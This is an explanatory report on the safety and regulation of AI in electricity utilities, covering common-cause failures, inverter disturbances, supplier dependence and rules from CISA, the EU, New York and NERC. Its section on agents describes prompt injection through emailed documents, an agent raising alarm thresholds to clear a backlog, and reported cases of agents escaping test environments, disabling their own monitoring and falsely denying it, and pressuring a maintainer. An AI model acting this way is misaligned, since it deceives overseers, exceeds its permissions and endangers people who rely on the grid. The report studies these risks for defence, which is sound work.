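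An agent is safer if it can only submit the request. A conventional program then checks the address against the meter number, sends a message to the phone number already on the account and waits a day for an objection. If the meter still shows normal use on Friday, somebody probably lives there, so the program leaves the power on until an employee has checked. At 10 kWh a day and 30 cents per kWh, each day of waiting costs the company about $3. A daily limit on disconnections, enforced by the meter-control software, would reduce the number of customers who lost power if an error affected many accounts.

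### Ofgem's guidance

Ofgem published the second version of its AI guidance on 13 May 2026. It describes good practice and adds no new legal duties, because Ofgem considers the existing rules suitable for AI. Suppliers must still follow their licences, which require fair treatment and restrict winter disconnections, whether an employee or an AI system makes the decision.

For customer service, Ofgem recommends assessing the risks first, testing and monitoring the system, and training staff to notice unfair treatment. It also recommends that companies tell customers when they use AI and give them a way to put mistakes right. The new version of its guidance adds a practice on transparency that includes keeping records to explain AI decisions and letting users challenge those that look wrong, both of which a household disconnected by mistake would need.

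Ofgem's customer service example is mainly about inaccurate information and unfair treatment. It doesn't discuss fallen wires or remote disconnection, and a separate example covers control of equipment. A supplier whose AI agent can access smart meters therefore needs to apply both examples. Ofgem's glossary supports this, since its definition of AI agents includes systems that send "instructions to physical equipment".

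Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, written with the Energy Ombudsman, tells consumers that companies should make it easy to reach a person and offer alternatives to people who can't or don't want to use digital tools. Customers who suspect that AI has led to unfair treatment can complain to the supplier and then to the Ombudsman, which settles disputes between customers and companies. This process works much better for a wrong bill than for a power cut in winter, when the customer needs someone who can restore the supply at once.

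In June 2026 Ofgem also began asking how companies can show that their AI works safely and fairly in practice. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) lists customer service, support for vulnerable people and billing among the growing uses of AI, and proposes no new requirements. In response, companies could report how many emergency messages their software misclassified and how many homes they disconnected by mistake. These figures would be a much better measure of safety than satisfaction scores or call times.

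## How wider use changes the scale of harm

The harm a faulty model can do depends on how many decisions rely on it, what equipment it can control and how many companies use it. All three seem to be growing, though it is hard to find out how fast.

### Adoption since 2024

NERC's 2024 industry survey on AI received only 47 responses. About 38% of respondents used AI for prediction, and 30% banned public AI tools. Of 16 uses, demand forecasting was the most advanced and AI-written switching orders were the least. With so few responses, the true share using AI for prediction could easily have been 24% or 52%, even if the respondents were typical. The survey is now mainly a record of how cautious companies were two years ago.

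Later surveys are mostly larger. Industrial News' *Utilities get the message about innovation and AI shows survey* reports that 96% of 166 industry leaders considered AI a strategic focus in 2025, but this figure measures enthusiasm more than use. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand, 53% to monitor and maintain equipment, and 48% in customer service.

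In April 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed one executive at each of 60 investor-owned US utilities. All 60 were piloting or deploying "traditional" AI, but that category includes optimisation algorithms, which utilities have used for decades. The results for specific uses are more informative. For 19 of 20 uses, more companies had deployed AI than were still piloting it.

The figures for AI agents are the least certain. Deloitte found that 38% of utilities were piloting or deploying them. S&P Global (2026), which surveyed utilities together with oil and gas companies, reports that 27% had fully integrated agents and another 33% used them in some departments or projects. Oddly, more respondents had fully integrated generative AI (35%) than pattern recognition (23%), a much older technology. Many may have taken "fully integrated" to mean that every employee has a chatbot.

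Surveys by suppliers should be treated with more caution. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) reports that 62% of utilities are deploying AI at scale, but Cisco sells the networks such AI needs. T&D World's *AI at the Grid Edge* reports that 41% have fully integrated AI, based on a survey by Itron, which makes smart meters.

None of these figures shows how many AI systems can open a breaker or a valve. A survey would be more useful for safety if it grouped uses by the harm they could do, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) does with its four levels of consequence. Regulators don't have this information either. According to Utility Dive, when New York's regulator ordered utilities in September 2026 to list their AI systems, it wrote that the "actual extent and scope" of their use was unclear.

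### The argument from spread

The case for expecting larger accidents has four steps.

1. Electricity companies pass more of their decisions through AI.
2. Some of this AI gains the authority to change equipment without approval.
3. Companies share models, data and suppliers.
4. Errors therefore occur at many sites at once, and safeguards designed for single failures may not contain them.

The argument doesn't require AI to become less accurate. It could hold even if every company that adopted AI made fewer mistakes than before.

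The surveys support the first step well, although organizations also abandon AI projects. S&P Global's respondents had terminated 34% of the AI projects they started in the past year, including 9% that they had already deployed. The more important objection is that AI replaces methods that also fail. If AI helps a utility find more rotten poles or forecast a cold morning more accurately, it removes some existing danger, so wider use could reduce harm overall.

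The evidence for the second step is weaker. According to S&P Global, companies intended about a quarter of recently funded AI projects to act without human intervention, and another quarter to do so under set conditions. But an autonomous project might do only routine work, such as sorting invoices. Cisco tells utilities that scaling up AI requires "machine-to-machine decisioning" instead of workflows that include a person. *Market Insight*, from the research firm Verdantix, finds that adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control. That fits the public evidence on transmission grids, where learned controllers are still mostly used in simulations.

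### How far network separation helps

Many companies separate their office networks from OT, so a faulty AI system in the billing department has no path to a breaker. Where the separation is real, this is a strong objection to the second step. One good method is a data diode, which physically lets data flow in only one direction, so measurements can leave the plant for analysis but no command can come back through the same link.

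Office networks are often not fully separated from control systems because staff and suppliers need remote access. In December 2015, attackers entered the office networks of three Ukrainian distribution companies through infected emails and stole login details that worked on the control systems. They used these to open breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to roughly 225,000 customers. Crews restored supply within hours by operating switches by hand, which they could do because the equipment still had manual controls.

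More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* describes a SANS Institute survey, sponsored by a security company, in which 21.5% of organisations reported a cyber incident affecting their industrial control systems or operational technology in the past year. Of these incidents, 40.3% caused downtime. Dragos, another security company, found that attackers in 2025 were studying how control loops in critical infrastructure work, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Attackers would need this knowledge to cause damage deliberately.

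AI gives companies a new reason to connect their IT and OT networks, because a maintenance model needs plant data and an agent is more useful if it can act on what it finds. Yet 44% of the utilities in Cisco's survey reported little or no cooperation between their IT and OT teams, so the staff who set an agent's permissions may not know which equipment it can access.

### Shared models, data and suppliers

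Few utilities build all their own AI. In S&P Global's survey, 49% of companies had developed some internally in the past year, but 46% had bought custom systems, 46% had received AI as an upgrade or add-on to existing software, and 45% had acquired hardware with AI built in. A company can therefore start using a new model without running an AI project, and two companies that buy different products may depend on the same model.

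Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that the same models and providers now appear in all five infrastructure sectors he examined. Small utilities may be especially dependent on them. A workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found large differences in the money, staff and data that infrastructure companies have for managing AI risks. Small cooperatives that can't afford to test a product will probably accept the supplier's test results.

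However, power systems vary widely. A combustion model for one turbine may be useless on another, and a demand model fitted to Arizona would not suit Quebec. Companies also retrain general models on their own records, which makes the models' errors less alike.

Variety in the models that companies use helps only if the companies don't share the part that fails. Neighbouring utilities may use different demand models but get their weather forecasts from the same supplier. If they also rely on each other for emergency imports, an error in those forecasts could leave them all short of power at once, with none able to supply the others.

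### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose ten power plants each produce 500 MW, and each has a safeguard that fails 1% of the times it is needed. If a plant's safeguard fails, the plant shuts down. All ten plants need their safeguards during the same disturbance. The system operator holds 1,000 MW of reserve, enough to replace two plants.

| | Ten independent safeguards | Ten that share one faulty model |
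|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | About 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | One in $10^{20}$ | 1% |

The average is the same in both columns. The shared model makes trouble-free disturbances more common, but it also makes a loss larger than the reserve nearly 90 times as likely. Testing a single plant couldn't reveal this, because each safeguard still works 99% of the time.

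Real safeguards lie between the two columns. Engineers often estimate the share of failures that come from a common cause, written $\beta$. If each of $n$ safeguards fails with probability $p$, then approximately

$$P(\text{all fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

With $p$ = 1% and $\beta$ = 10%, two safeguards protecting the same machine both fail 0.108% of the time. Ten would all fail 0.100% of the time, so the other eight add almost no protection. Reducing $\beta$, for example by making one safeguard a simple pressure switch, would be much more effective.

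AI can make each plant safer and still make it more likely that the region runs out of reserve. Suppose the ten plants' old safeguards each failed 2% of the time, independently, and a shared model fails only 1% of the time, but at every plant at once. The chance that three or more safeguards fail together then rises from about 0.09% to 1%. The old safeguards may also have had shared weaknesses, which would make the comparison more favourable to AI.

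Using more models helps, but two are not enough. If each of two models ran five plants, a fault in either would remove 2,500 MW, still more than the reserve. If each of five models ran two plants, the reserve would cover the loss from a fault in any one model, and the chance of losing three or more plants would fall to about 0.1%. However, someone would have to test and maintain all five models.

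### Solar inverters during the Blue Cut fire

A common-cause failure that didn't involve AI occurred in southern California on 16 August 2016. At 11:45 am, the Blue Cut fire, burning under transmission lines, caused a short circuit between two wires of a 500,000-volt line. Protective equipment cleared the fault normally in about 42 milliseconds. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) found that 1,178 MW of solar generation stopped, even though the fault didn't cut off any solar plant from the grid.

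About 700 MW of that loss came from inverters that misread the frequency. An inverter tracks the timing of the voltage wave, and a short circuit can suddenly shift that timing. In simplified form, the resulting error in the measured frequency is

$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta\varphi}{360^\circ \times T}$$

where $\Delta\varphi$ is the shift in degrees and $T$ is the time over which the inverter measures. A backward shift of only 11 degrees, measured over 10 thousandths of a second, looks like a fall of about 3 Hz. Averaged over five seconds, it would look like 0.006 Hz.

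The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds if the frequency was 57 Hz or lower, but the grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Inverters supplying roughly another 450 MW paused because the voltage briefly fell below 90% of normal, then took about two minutes to return to full output.

Manufacturers had misread a reliability standard and built the mistake into their inverters. The standard listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz, which they took to mean that their equipment had to disconnect immediately. NERC recommended clarifying that the standard allowed immediate disconnection but did not require it. The manufacturer whose inverters had measured the frequency incorrectly agreed to add a five-second delay before they disconnect for low frequency.

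The operators then found that similar losses had happened 11 times between that August day and the following May. The problem continued after the first repairs. WECC oversees reliability in the region, and its *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more disturbances in 2024. The largest cut the output of 28 solar and wind units by 1,046 MW, although protection had again cleared the original fault correctly.

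A learned model with a similar flaw would be harder to repair. Engineers could trace the inverters' error to one setting and add a delay, whereas retraining a neural network to handle such faults might change its response to other faults. Conventional equipment can also be hard to fix. One manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage.

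### What relays and reserves can absorb

The best objection to the fourth step is that protection relays and automatic load shedding work without AI. The Blue Cut event didn't come close to triggering load shedding. Losing 1,178 MW lowered the frequency by about 0.13 Hz, so by simple proportion it would have taken a sudden loss of roughly 4,400 MW to reach the 59.5 Hz threshold.

NERC's simulations showed that with more solar power on the grid, one fault could push the voltage below 90% of normal at about 7,200 MW of inverters. The grid could avoid load shedding as long as the inverters returned to full output within five seconds, so its safety margin depended on a software setting in thousands of devices.

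Relays also can't stop equipment that acts before they do. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, points out that the Californian inverters could cut their output before the line's protection had cleared the fault. And relays don't check whether a schedule has left enough plants running or whether a line rating is too high. They limit the damage from many AI errors but don't prevent them, and limiting the damage from a large error may mean disconnecting a city.

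### Attacks on shared models

An attacker who wants to affect many companies has good reason to target something they share, for example by poisoning a supplier's training data. Suppose a supplier trains an inspection model on photographs from many utilities, and an attacker relabels pictures of one kind of cracked insulator as healthy. The model still detects other defects, so its overall accuracy hardly changes. If that defect appears in one photograph in 10,000, a test on 5,000 photographs has only a 39% chance of including it, and a single miss would look like an ordinary error. Utilities can make such tampering easier to detect by testing each type of defect separately, on photographs the supplier has never had.

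An attacker can manipulate a model's inputs without changing the model itself, as in the attacks on demand forecasts that used false temperatures. If the attacker alters one utility's data, neighbouring utilities can still sell it emergency power. An attack on a weather supplier that they all use could leave them all short of power at the same time.

An attacker could also alter a model or its software before the supplier delivers it. In Cisco's survey, 35% of utilities named attacks through suppliers and other third parties among their main worries. A supplier can cause similar damage by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

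Suppliers can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it in stages. If a supplier serves 20 plants and updates two of them at least a day before the rest, a fault that appears within that day affects only those two. Staged updates don't help against a flaw that appears only in a heatwave or when an attacker chooses to trigger it. By then all 20 plants have the update and must fall back on conventional control.

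### Agents between the office and the plant

An AI agent can connect systems that engineers meant to keep apart. Suppose a utility lets an agent read contractors' emails, search procedures, write work orders and change alarm settings in the plant's monitoring software. An attacker could hide instructions in an emailed document, and the agent might follow them because an LLM doesn't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those in the text it reads. The attacker could then use the agent's permissions without stealing a password.

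The agent could cause harm even without an attacker. If a manager asked it to clear a backlog of alarms before Monday, it could do so by raising the alarm thresholds. A bearing could then overheat without a warning.

Companies are adopting AI agents before the public can see what the agents do. Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper plans to use them to "execute multi-step processes autonomously" but declined to say which processes. The utility says people will remain responsible for accountability and risk management, and its announced projects involve forecasting and finance, not control of equipment.

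General-purpose agents have already behaved in ways that would be dangerous in a power plant. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that leading models were escaping test environments and hacking live systems on the internet. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). An agent that did the same with plant alarms could remove a warning and then report that it was still active.

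*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the attacks, even though the model often answered that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. Correct answers to safety questions are therefore poor evidence of how an agent will act when it has login access.

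These cases show that written instructions are a weak limit on agents. If an agent only needs to read alarms, the company should give it an account that can't change them. The cases don't show how often an agent would misbehave at a utility. The British test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking, and newer models attacked less. The agents were also working with ordinary software, which they know well, whereas a mechanical overspeed trip has no login and much plant equipment uses specialised protocols.

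### Why the record of accidents is incomplete

AI played no known part in the 2003 blackout, the Sayano-Shushenskaya disaster, the Camp Fire or the Iberian blackout. These accidents leave open whether learned models have caused others. In a milder failure that is public, PG&E blamed an AI tool for wrong power restoration times in San Francisco.

Accidents involving AI could easily be recorded under another cause. Suppose a model overestimates the wind cooling a power line, and the line overheats, sags into a tree and starts a fire. Investigators find a burnt branch and a line that was carrying less than its recorded limit. Unless somebody saved the model's wind estimate and compares it with the real wind, the investigators will blame poor tree trimming, which would be partly right because the tree was also too tall.

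An investigator needs a record of the model's inputs, version and output, and of what the operator or software did next. Most utilities probably lack such a record, as the expert quoted by Wilden warned. Monitoring of operational technology is also patchy. In a SANS Institute survey, only 13% of respondents said they could fully observe every stage of an attack on industrial systems.

Full records of a simple model take up little storage, so lack of space is a poor reason not to keep them. Software that updates 500 line ratings every hour makes about 4.4 million calculations a year. At one kilobyte each, the full record would fit on a cheap memory stick. Keeping useful records of an agent is harder, because it may read thousands of documents and use several companies' software in a single task.

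The people best placed to find an AI error may also have reasons not to, because they could be held responsible for it. S&P Global asked energy companies who is responsible when an autonomous system has an unintended result. The most common answers were the team that built or deployed the system (36%) and the supplier (26%). These two groups are often the only ones who can interpret the system's logs.

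A clean history is much less reassuring when records are poor. If 100 companies each used a model for a year and none had a serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as about three accidents per 100 companies a year, at 95% confidence. If investigators would recognise the model's role in only one accident in five, the true rate could be as high as about 15 per 100 with the same clean record. Records also leave out the accidents that models prevent, such as a fire avoided because a model spotted a worn hook.

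Substation records made it possible to work out what solar inverters had measured during the Blue Cut fire. SCADA sampled the solar plants' output only about once every four seconds, too slowly to show this. But fault recorders in nearby substations had saved the distorted voltage wave. When manufacturers played it back into their inverters, one model showed a frequency close to 57 Hz.

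## What regulators require

Few binding rules for electricity companies mention AI. Most govern what equipment does, regardless of the software that runs it, and nuclear regulators and Ofgem have so far relied mainly on such rules. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its strictest duties will not apply to electricity supply until December 2027.

### Voluntary guidance from nine agencies

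The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025, with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The guidance creates no legal duties, and each of its main measures would prevent only some failures.

| What CISA advises | A failure this would address | A failure this would miss |
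|---|---|---|
| Limit active control without a person in the loop | A program repeats a bad command before anyone notices | An operator with two minutes and no independent reading approves a bad command |
| Keep a fallback to conventional or manual operation | A voltage controller crashes or stops receiving data | A line rating is too high but looks normal, so nobody switches to the fallback |
| Send data out of OT without giving AI standing access | An intruder reaches breakers through a maintenance model's connection | A wrong bolt setting reaches a pump in a work order |
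| Keep LLMs out of safety decisions | An LLM decides when to reconnect a line | A planner copies an LLM's wrong answer and makes the decision |

CISA recommends setting thresholds for performance and safety, and returning to non-AI systems when the AI's output falls below them. This works only if the measure used for the threshold can detect the AI's errors. In Bare's forest corridor, a threshold based on a separate sag sensor would have helped, but one based on the model's own error estimate would not, because the bad wind estimates looked as reliable as the good ones.

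To keep AI out of operational technology (OT), CISA prefers designs in which the control system pushes selected data to a buffer outside its network, where the AI reads them. The AI needs no inbound connection, so this design suits forecasting and maintenance. It does not suit closed-loop control, because the AI would have to send commands back.

The firmest advice in CISA's guidance is to keep LLMs out of safety decisions, but the guidance does not define the term. Reconnecting a line is clearly a safety decision. A planner who asks an LLM for a bolt setting probably thinks of it as looking up a number, although a wrong answer could disable a reactor's cooling pump. CISA warns that false information given to decision makers can lead to unsafe conditions and damaged equipment, so companies would be wise to apply the advice to searching documents for safety work too.

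CISA's guidance also includes a fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The goals are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. The assessment omits the more dangerous error of missing a generator that is about to fail. More usefully, the guidance elsewhere tells companies to compare false alarms with the number of real faults, which shows when most alarms are false.

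CISA advises companies to ask suppliers which products contain AI, insist on being able to switch it off, and require suppliers to report any discovery that the AI can give improper advice. One such report could protect every plant that uses the same model. A large utility can put these terms in a contract, but a small cooperative may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. CISA also recommends logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary programs, which would help investigators find out whether a model caused an accident.

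### Safety components in the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's definition of a safety component because lawmakers thought the old wording could cover too many harmless systems.

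An AI system can qualify either because it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or because its failure would endanger them. The new articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The exclusion does not apply if a failure "would endanger health and safety".

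That clause matters because the supplier determines the intended purpose, so a supplier who wants to avoid the duties has a reason to describe a voltage controller as an energy-saving tool.

The European Commission, which drafts and helps enforce EU law, has proposed a narrower reading in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, two months before the amendments took effect. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft applies the high-risk rules for infrastructure only to systems that directly protect its physical integrity. The company using the system must also be a "critical entity", which means that a national government has designated it under a separate EU law. A charging company without that designation could control more power than a nuclear reactor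 produces and still be outside these rules.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically mentions that those people need to be aware of automation bias. Suppliers of systems used in electricity supply generally assess their own compliance, with no outside inspector. Companies that use the systems must follow the instructions, assign competent staff, monitor the results and keep logs for at least six months. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

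Suppliers must also report serious incidents, including deaths and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ended within a day might not count as irreversible, but suppliers would still have to report any deaths it caused.

### Dates and older systems

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws.

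AI built into machinery no longer falls directly under the Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission can set AI requirements under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead. This could affect software sold as part of a turbine. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A trip system of this kind inside a machine could therefore face a stricter check than a voltage controller in a control room that also uses machine learning.

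According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act doesn't apply to a high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. This gives companies a reason to install systems early. The rule also suits machine learning poorly, because a company may retrain a model every few months without changing what engineers would normally call its design. If retraining doesn't count as a significant change, a model installed in 2027 could behave quite differently by 2030 and still be exempt.

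### A forecast, an assistant and a voltage controller

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists demand forecasting as an example outside the high-risk category, because separate systems handle the core safety functions. The Commission also excludes systems that forecast grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It acknowledges that an error in these forecasts could affect grid stability and supply, but excludes them because it sees no direct link to harm.

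This is reasonable while operators hold reserves that don't depend on the forecast, but much less convincing if the same model also sets the reserve level. A court could classify such a model as high-risk under the clause on dangerous failures.

An operator assistant is harder to classify. The Commission's examples include AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but exclude AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check or warns the control room of an impending outage. An assistant like SEA-IT, which explains alarms and proposes actions, seems to fit both the included and the excluded kinds.

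The Commission excludes the outage warning on the grounds that even a wrong warning creates no outage. This reasoning considers only false alarms and overlooks alarms that fail to sound, which misled FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. An assistant should count as high-risk once operators depend on it to notice trouble, even if a person makes the final decision.

The Commission gives no example of a voltage controller. The controller tested in Jiangsu was rewarded both for keeping voltage within limits and for reducing energy losses. The first purpose protects equipment, so the controller would probably qualify on that basis. If the supplier mentioned only energy savings, the controller could still qualify because of what its failure might cause, since the Iberian blackout showed that uncontrolled voltage can cut power to two countries. A controller that sent commands without approval at a designated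 transmission company would therefore very likely be high-risk, while one that only calculated settings for a study probably would not.

None of these classifications is certain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### New York's inventory

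New York's Public Service Commission didn't know what AI its utilities were using, so on 17 September 2026 it launched an inquiry covering gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). According to Utility Dive, the order requires "a complete inventory" of AI uses and each company's policies and procedures, which the regulator will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for managing AI.

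The companies had 60 days to file, until about 16 November, and must then report twice a year. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says the companies must also identify the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. National Grid, one of the state's largest utilities, promised to provide its inventory. The press does not appear to have reported on any completed inventories by early December.

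The order covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This includes even a simple regression that forecasts demand, so a long list of systems won't necessarily mean high risk. The regulator would learn more from knowing what equipment each system can control, and which companies depend on the same supplier's model, than from knowing the type of model.

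Twice-yearly reports have a clear advantage over a single survey because suppliers add AI to existing software through updates, and a company that has to renew its list every six months has a reason to look for these additions.

The order does not forbid any use of AI. Binding limits may come from a separate proceeding, opened in June 2025, on draft cybersecurity rules for the state's utilities (Hodgson Russ, *The New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps*).

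Arizona's regulator has taken a gentler approach. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) asks electricity, gas and larger water companies to describe how they use AI in operations, including forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. Because this is a request rather than an order, companies with the weakest controls have the least reason to answer. The announcement is mostly about efficiency and better service.

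### Reliability standards that never mention AI

North America's high-voltage grid already has binding standards, which NERC writes and FERC approves for the United States. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, after the 2003 blackout, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover work done with AI because they set duties for companies, whatever tools those companies use.

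Several of these duties address failures that AI could cause. Owners must document how they calculate equipment ratings, so a company that rated its lines with a learned model would have to explain the method and its assumptions. Transmission operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. They also need a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm software itself has failed, which FirstEnergy lacked. People on duty in transmission control rooms must hold a NERC certificate, so a company could not have an AI agent run the room alone.

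NERC's cybersecurity standards require companies to protect any computing device whose failure or misuse could harm the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. Companies can't exclude a device because a backup exists.

By this test, a closed-loop voltage controller is covered whether it uses a neural network or simple arithmetic. A day-ahead forecast normally is not, because its errors take hours to have an effect. An operator assistant is again an intermediate case, since a corrupted version could meet the test if staff act on its advice within minutes.

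Companies have to control access to covered systems, authorise and test changes to them, and manage risks from suppliers. These requirements would make it much harder for an attacker to replace a model or secretly give an agent access to breakers, but a secure model can still forecast wind incorrectly. The rules on changes were also written for conventional software, and they don't specify whether new weights from routine retraining need the same approval as a new program.

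The biggest gap is in lower-voltage local networks. NERC's standards generally cover equipment at 100,000 volts and above, which leaves out most neighbourhood lines, home batteries, car chargers and smart meters. State regulators oversee many of the companies involved, but their rules vary, and they may not know what AI is in use until they take an inventory like New York's.

### Functional safety and learned models

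The main international standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a system that acts only occasionally, such as an overspeed trip, fails in fewer than one in 10 of the cases where it is needed. The limit is one in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4.

The standard requires more than test results, even for the lower levels that testing alone could demonstrate. Level 2, for example, takes only about 300 realistic tests without a failure. Engineers must also write down each safety requirement, trace it to the part of the program that carries it out, and review that part. In conventional software, they can point to the line that trips a turbine at 110% of normal speed, but no single weight in a neural network does this.

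IEC 61508's 2010 edition says very little about AI. It lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards, so a company that chooses it anyway has to justify the choice. A 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, TR 5469, sorts AI into three groups: AI that existing safety methods can handle, AI that needs extra measures, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. The report contains no requirements, but the two bodies have been working on a specification, TS 22440, that would set some.

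CISA similarly notes that, across the wider field, current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards operational technology (OT) requires. It also considers it unresolved whether tools for explaining a model's decisions would be adequate for OT.

For now, the most practical approach is for a separate conventional trip to meet the required level without help from a learned tuner. The engineers then have to show that no output of the tuner can disable the trip, which is far easier than showing that every output is safe. These standards bind a company only where a law, regulator or contract requires them, though insurers and customers often insist on them.

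### New rules or existing duties

| Rules | What brings a use of AI under them | Are they binding? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | It works in or with OT | No |
| EU AI Act | It has a safety purpose or a dangerous failure, at a designated company | From 2 December 2027 |
| New York's order | A regulated utility uses it | Yes, but only for reporting |
| NERC cybersecurity standards | It could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes | Yes |
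| IEC 61508 | It carries out a safety function | Where a law, regulator or contract requires it |

EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an opinion article that appears to come from a technology supplier, argues that any action that changes the state of the grid should trace back to a human decision or a "human-approved protocol", with every step shown in a tamper-proof record.

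The record is a good idea however fast the control acts. The effect of requiring human authority depends on what counts as an approved protocol. If the rule did not allow approved protocols, it would ban governors and automatic generation control. But allowing them means an engineer could approve a neural network once and let it run, so the rule would be useful only if it also specified the evidence needed for approval.

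EEPower also argues against detailed rules, since AI changes in months while rulemaking takes years, and a rule written for one state's grid may not suit another's. The AI Act is good evidence for this. Its high-risk duties were delayed by 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. During that time, duties that don't mention AI still applied to every model on the high-voltage grid.

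Rules about physical effects also avoid arguments over what counts as AI. Britain's random delay for car chargers limits the sudden jump in demand whether the chargers follow a neural network, a timer or a shared price. A rule limited to AI would not have covered chargers that follow a timer or a shared price.

Existing rules are weaker against risks specific to learned models. A company can comply with every NERC standard without knowing that its neighbours use the same weather model, and a regulator that penalises bad outcomes will learn little from an accident if there is no record of what the model did. To address these gaps, regulators should require companies to treat retraining as a change that needs testing and approval, keep a record of each model's inputs and version, and tell the regulator who supplied it. Regulators would not need to agree on a definition of AI first if they applied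 these requirements to any software that engineers fit to data and that can affect equipment or a customer's supply.
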